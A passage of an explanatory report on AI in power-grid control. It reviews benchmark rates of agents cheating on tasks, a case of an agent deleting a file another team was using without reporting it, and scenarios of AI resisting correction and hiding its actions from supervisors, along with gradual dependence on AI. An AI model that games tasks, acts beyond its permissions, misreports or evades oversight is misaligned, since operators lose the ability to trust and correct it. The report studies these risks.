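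Much of the recent evidence on such shortcuts comes from general-purpose agents. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and averages their results across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a worst score of 62.8 per cent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

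These percentages don't apply to a narrow plant controller. The controller in the Trane tests, for example, could only choose cooling settings, so it couldn't delete files, tamper with its own score or submit a misleading report. The shortcuts it could take depend on what its reward and limits leave out, which a test of office and software tasks doesn't measure.

The results are more relevant to proposals for language-model agents in control rooms. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found cheating in all of the institute's capability tests and warns that it could cause harm in high-stakes uses. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, makes the same connection. It seems a fair warning about giving the same model more authority. The large gap between the best and worst models also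 suggests that cheating depends heavily on how developers train them, so a grid company's choice of model would matter a great deal.

In the most severe version, an AI with the wrong goal would also resist correction. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with people able to regain it only through extreme effort or sacrifice, or not at all. This would require an AI that can undermine oversight, a tendency to do so, and a setting that allows it. Some experts find the scenario implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the necessary capabilities, partly because they could not work alone for long enough. Agents have since become able to complete much longer tasks.

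Infrastructure companies have most influence over the setting. Bengio and colleagues describe it by how critical the system is (energy grids are one example), what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. GridOptions advises on a critical system without permission to act, while the ENEOS controller can act on only two valves. A general-purpose agent with an internet connection and authority over a national grid would rank high on all three, and no grid company is known to use one. Supervisors would have to catch this danger before anyone granted the permissions, because afterwards they could not trust reports from a system that was hiding its actions.

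### Dependence that builds up over years

Bengio and colleagues distinguish this active loss of control from a passive kind, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they can no longer do without it. This can happen without any malfunction if the AI works well for long enough.

As the amount of work grows, staff could lose the ability to take over from an AI, as Great Britain's balancing actions illustrate. At the average rate of June 2026, about two engineers could still send them all by hand. If the number grew by 30 per cent a year (an invented rate), it would reach about 63 a minute after ten years, and sending them by hand would take about 25 engineers. That is nearly as many people as the control rooms had for all their tasks in 2023, so the staff could still override the AI but could not do its work themselves.

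Conventional dispatch software could take over instead, if the company still maintained it. The dependence would be deeper if the company changed the grid itself to suit the AI. Because the AI can relieve overloads quickly, the company might let lines run at 90 per cent of their limits instead of 70 and put off building new ones. In the earlier example of an overheating line, a person would then have 1.1 minutes to decide on switching instead of 5.2.

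People's skills also fade, possibly sooner than companies expect. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors who had used AI for several months became about 6 per cent worse at finding tumours without it. Reading scans is different from running a grid, but the study suggests that skills can start to decline within months.

A supervisor could not notice such a slow change during a single shift. Managers or regulators would have to look for it, for example by switching off the AI in one region for a day each year and recording how well the staff and the fallback system perform. If the company considers this test too dangerous to run, that would show it already depends on the AI.

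Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that New York's Public Service Commission opened an inquiry on 17 September 2026 and gave electricity, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*, calls the inquiry an audit, but it has not yet established how dependent the utilities are on AI. The commission worries about errors, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", and noted that the extent of AI use is unclear. The known uses include predicting outages, inspecting equipment and analysing drone images of vegetation, none of which gives the AI control of the grid.

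The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) says that utilities must report twice a year and specify what kind of model they use. The commission's definition of AI covers systems that make predictions as well as those that make decisions. To show how much they depend on AI, utilities would also have to report how long they could operate without each system.

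*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) extends a similar worry to whole societies. It argues that gradual progress in AI, even without a sudden leap or a hostile system, could erode human influence over economies, governments and culture to the point of existential catastrophe. These institutions have served people partly because they needed people's work and cooperation, and AI could remove that need. For example, a grid company that can run without its operators no longer has to listen when they call a practice unsafe.

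*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how small disruptions might gradually weaken a system's resilience until one critical event causes a catastrophe. A grid company, for example, might retire a fallback, reduce its staff and run its power lines closer to capacity. Each change would seem harmless until the AI failed during a storm.

Both papers offer projections, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that technology advances without interruption while people lose power. This criticism is partly valid for infrastructure, where large failures tend to prompt new rules, as the Iberian blackout did. But dependence on AI may cause no visible failure for years, and by the time a blackout reveals it, returning to human control could take a decade of training and construction.

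### Rare catastrophes and ordinary blackouts

The main reason not to worry about a large-scale failure is that today's AI controllers control little, but this will change if companies give them wider authority, as Yokogawa has already done at the Fadhili gas plant. Independent relays and interlocks also still provide protection, though less against worn breakers or a faulty shared sensor.

People and conventional software cause blackouts too. In August 2003, the alarm software at an Ohio power company failed unnoticed, and its operators did not realise how many lines they were losing. Refusing automation would preserve such weaknesses, along with higher costs and slower responses. Bengio and colleagues describe the same trade-off for policymakers, who may give up benefits by restricting AI in critical settings, but may increase risk by allowing it widely if the safeguards prove inadequate.

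Even a small chance of a national blackout could outweigh a reduction in regional ones. In a rough calculation, a regional blackout counts as one unit of harm and a national blackout as 100. If human operators cause a regional blackout every ten years, and an AI would halve that rate but add a yearly chance *p* of a national blackout, the expected harm per year is 0.1 with human operators and 0.05 + 100*p* with the AI. The AI is therefore better only if *p* is below one in 2,000.

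The answer changes greatly if the AI also prevents national blackouts. If the existing system has one every 50 years and the AI would prevent half of them, AI control remains the better choice as long as *p* is below about one in 95. (All these figures are invented.) Whether AI control is better therefore depends less on how many small failures it avoids than on whether it prevents more large failures than it causes.

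A good safety record can't quickly show that the risk of catastrophe is low. If a controller runs for *n* years without a catastrophe, we can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the yearly risk is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Showing that it is below one in 95 would take about 285 years of operation, and below one in 2,000 about 6,000 years. A hundred grids could together collect 6,000 years of operation in 60 years, but those years would count fully only if the controllers were independent. If they all ran copies of one model, their combined record would provide much less evidence about a fault that could disable them all on the same day.
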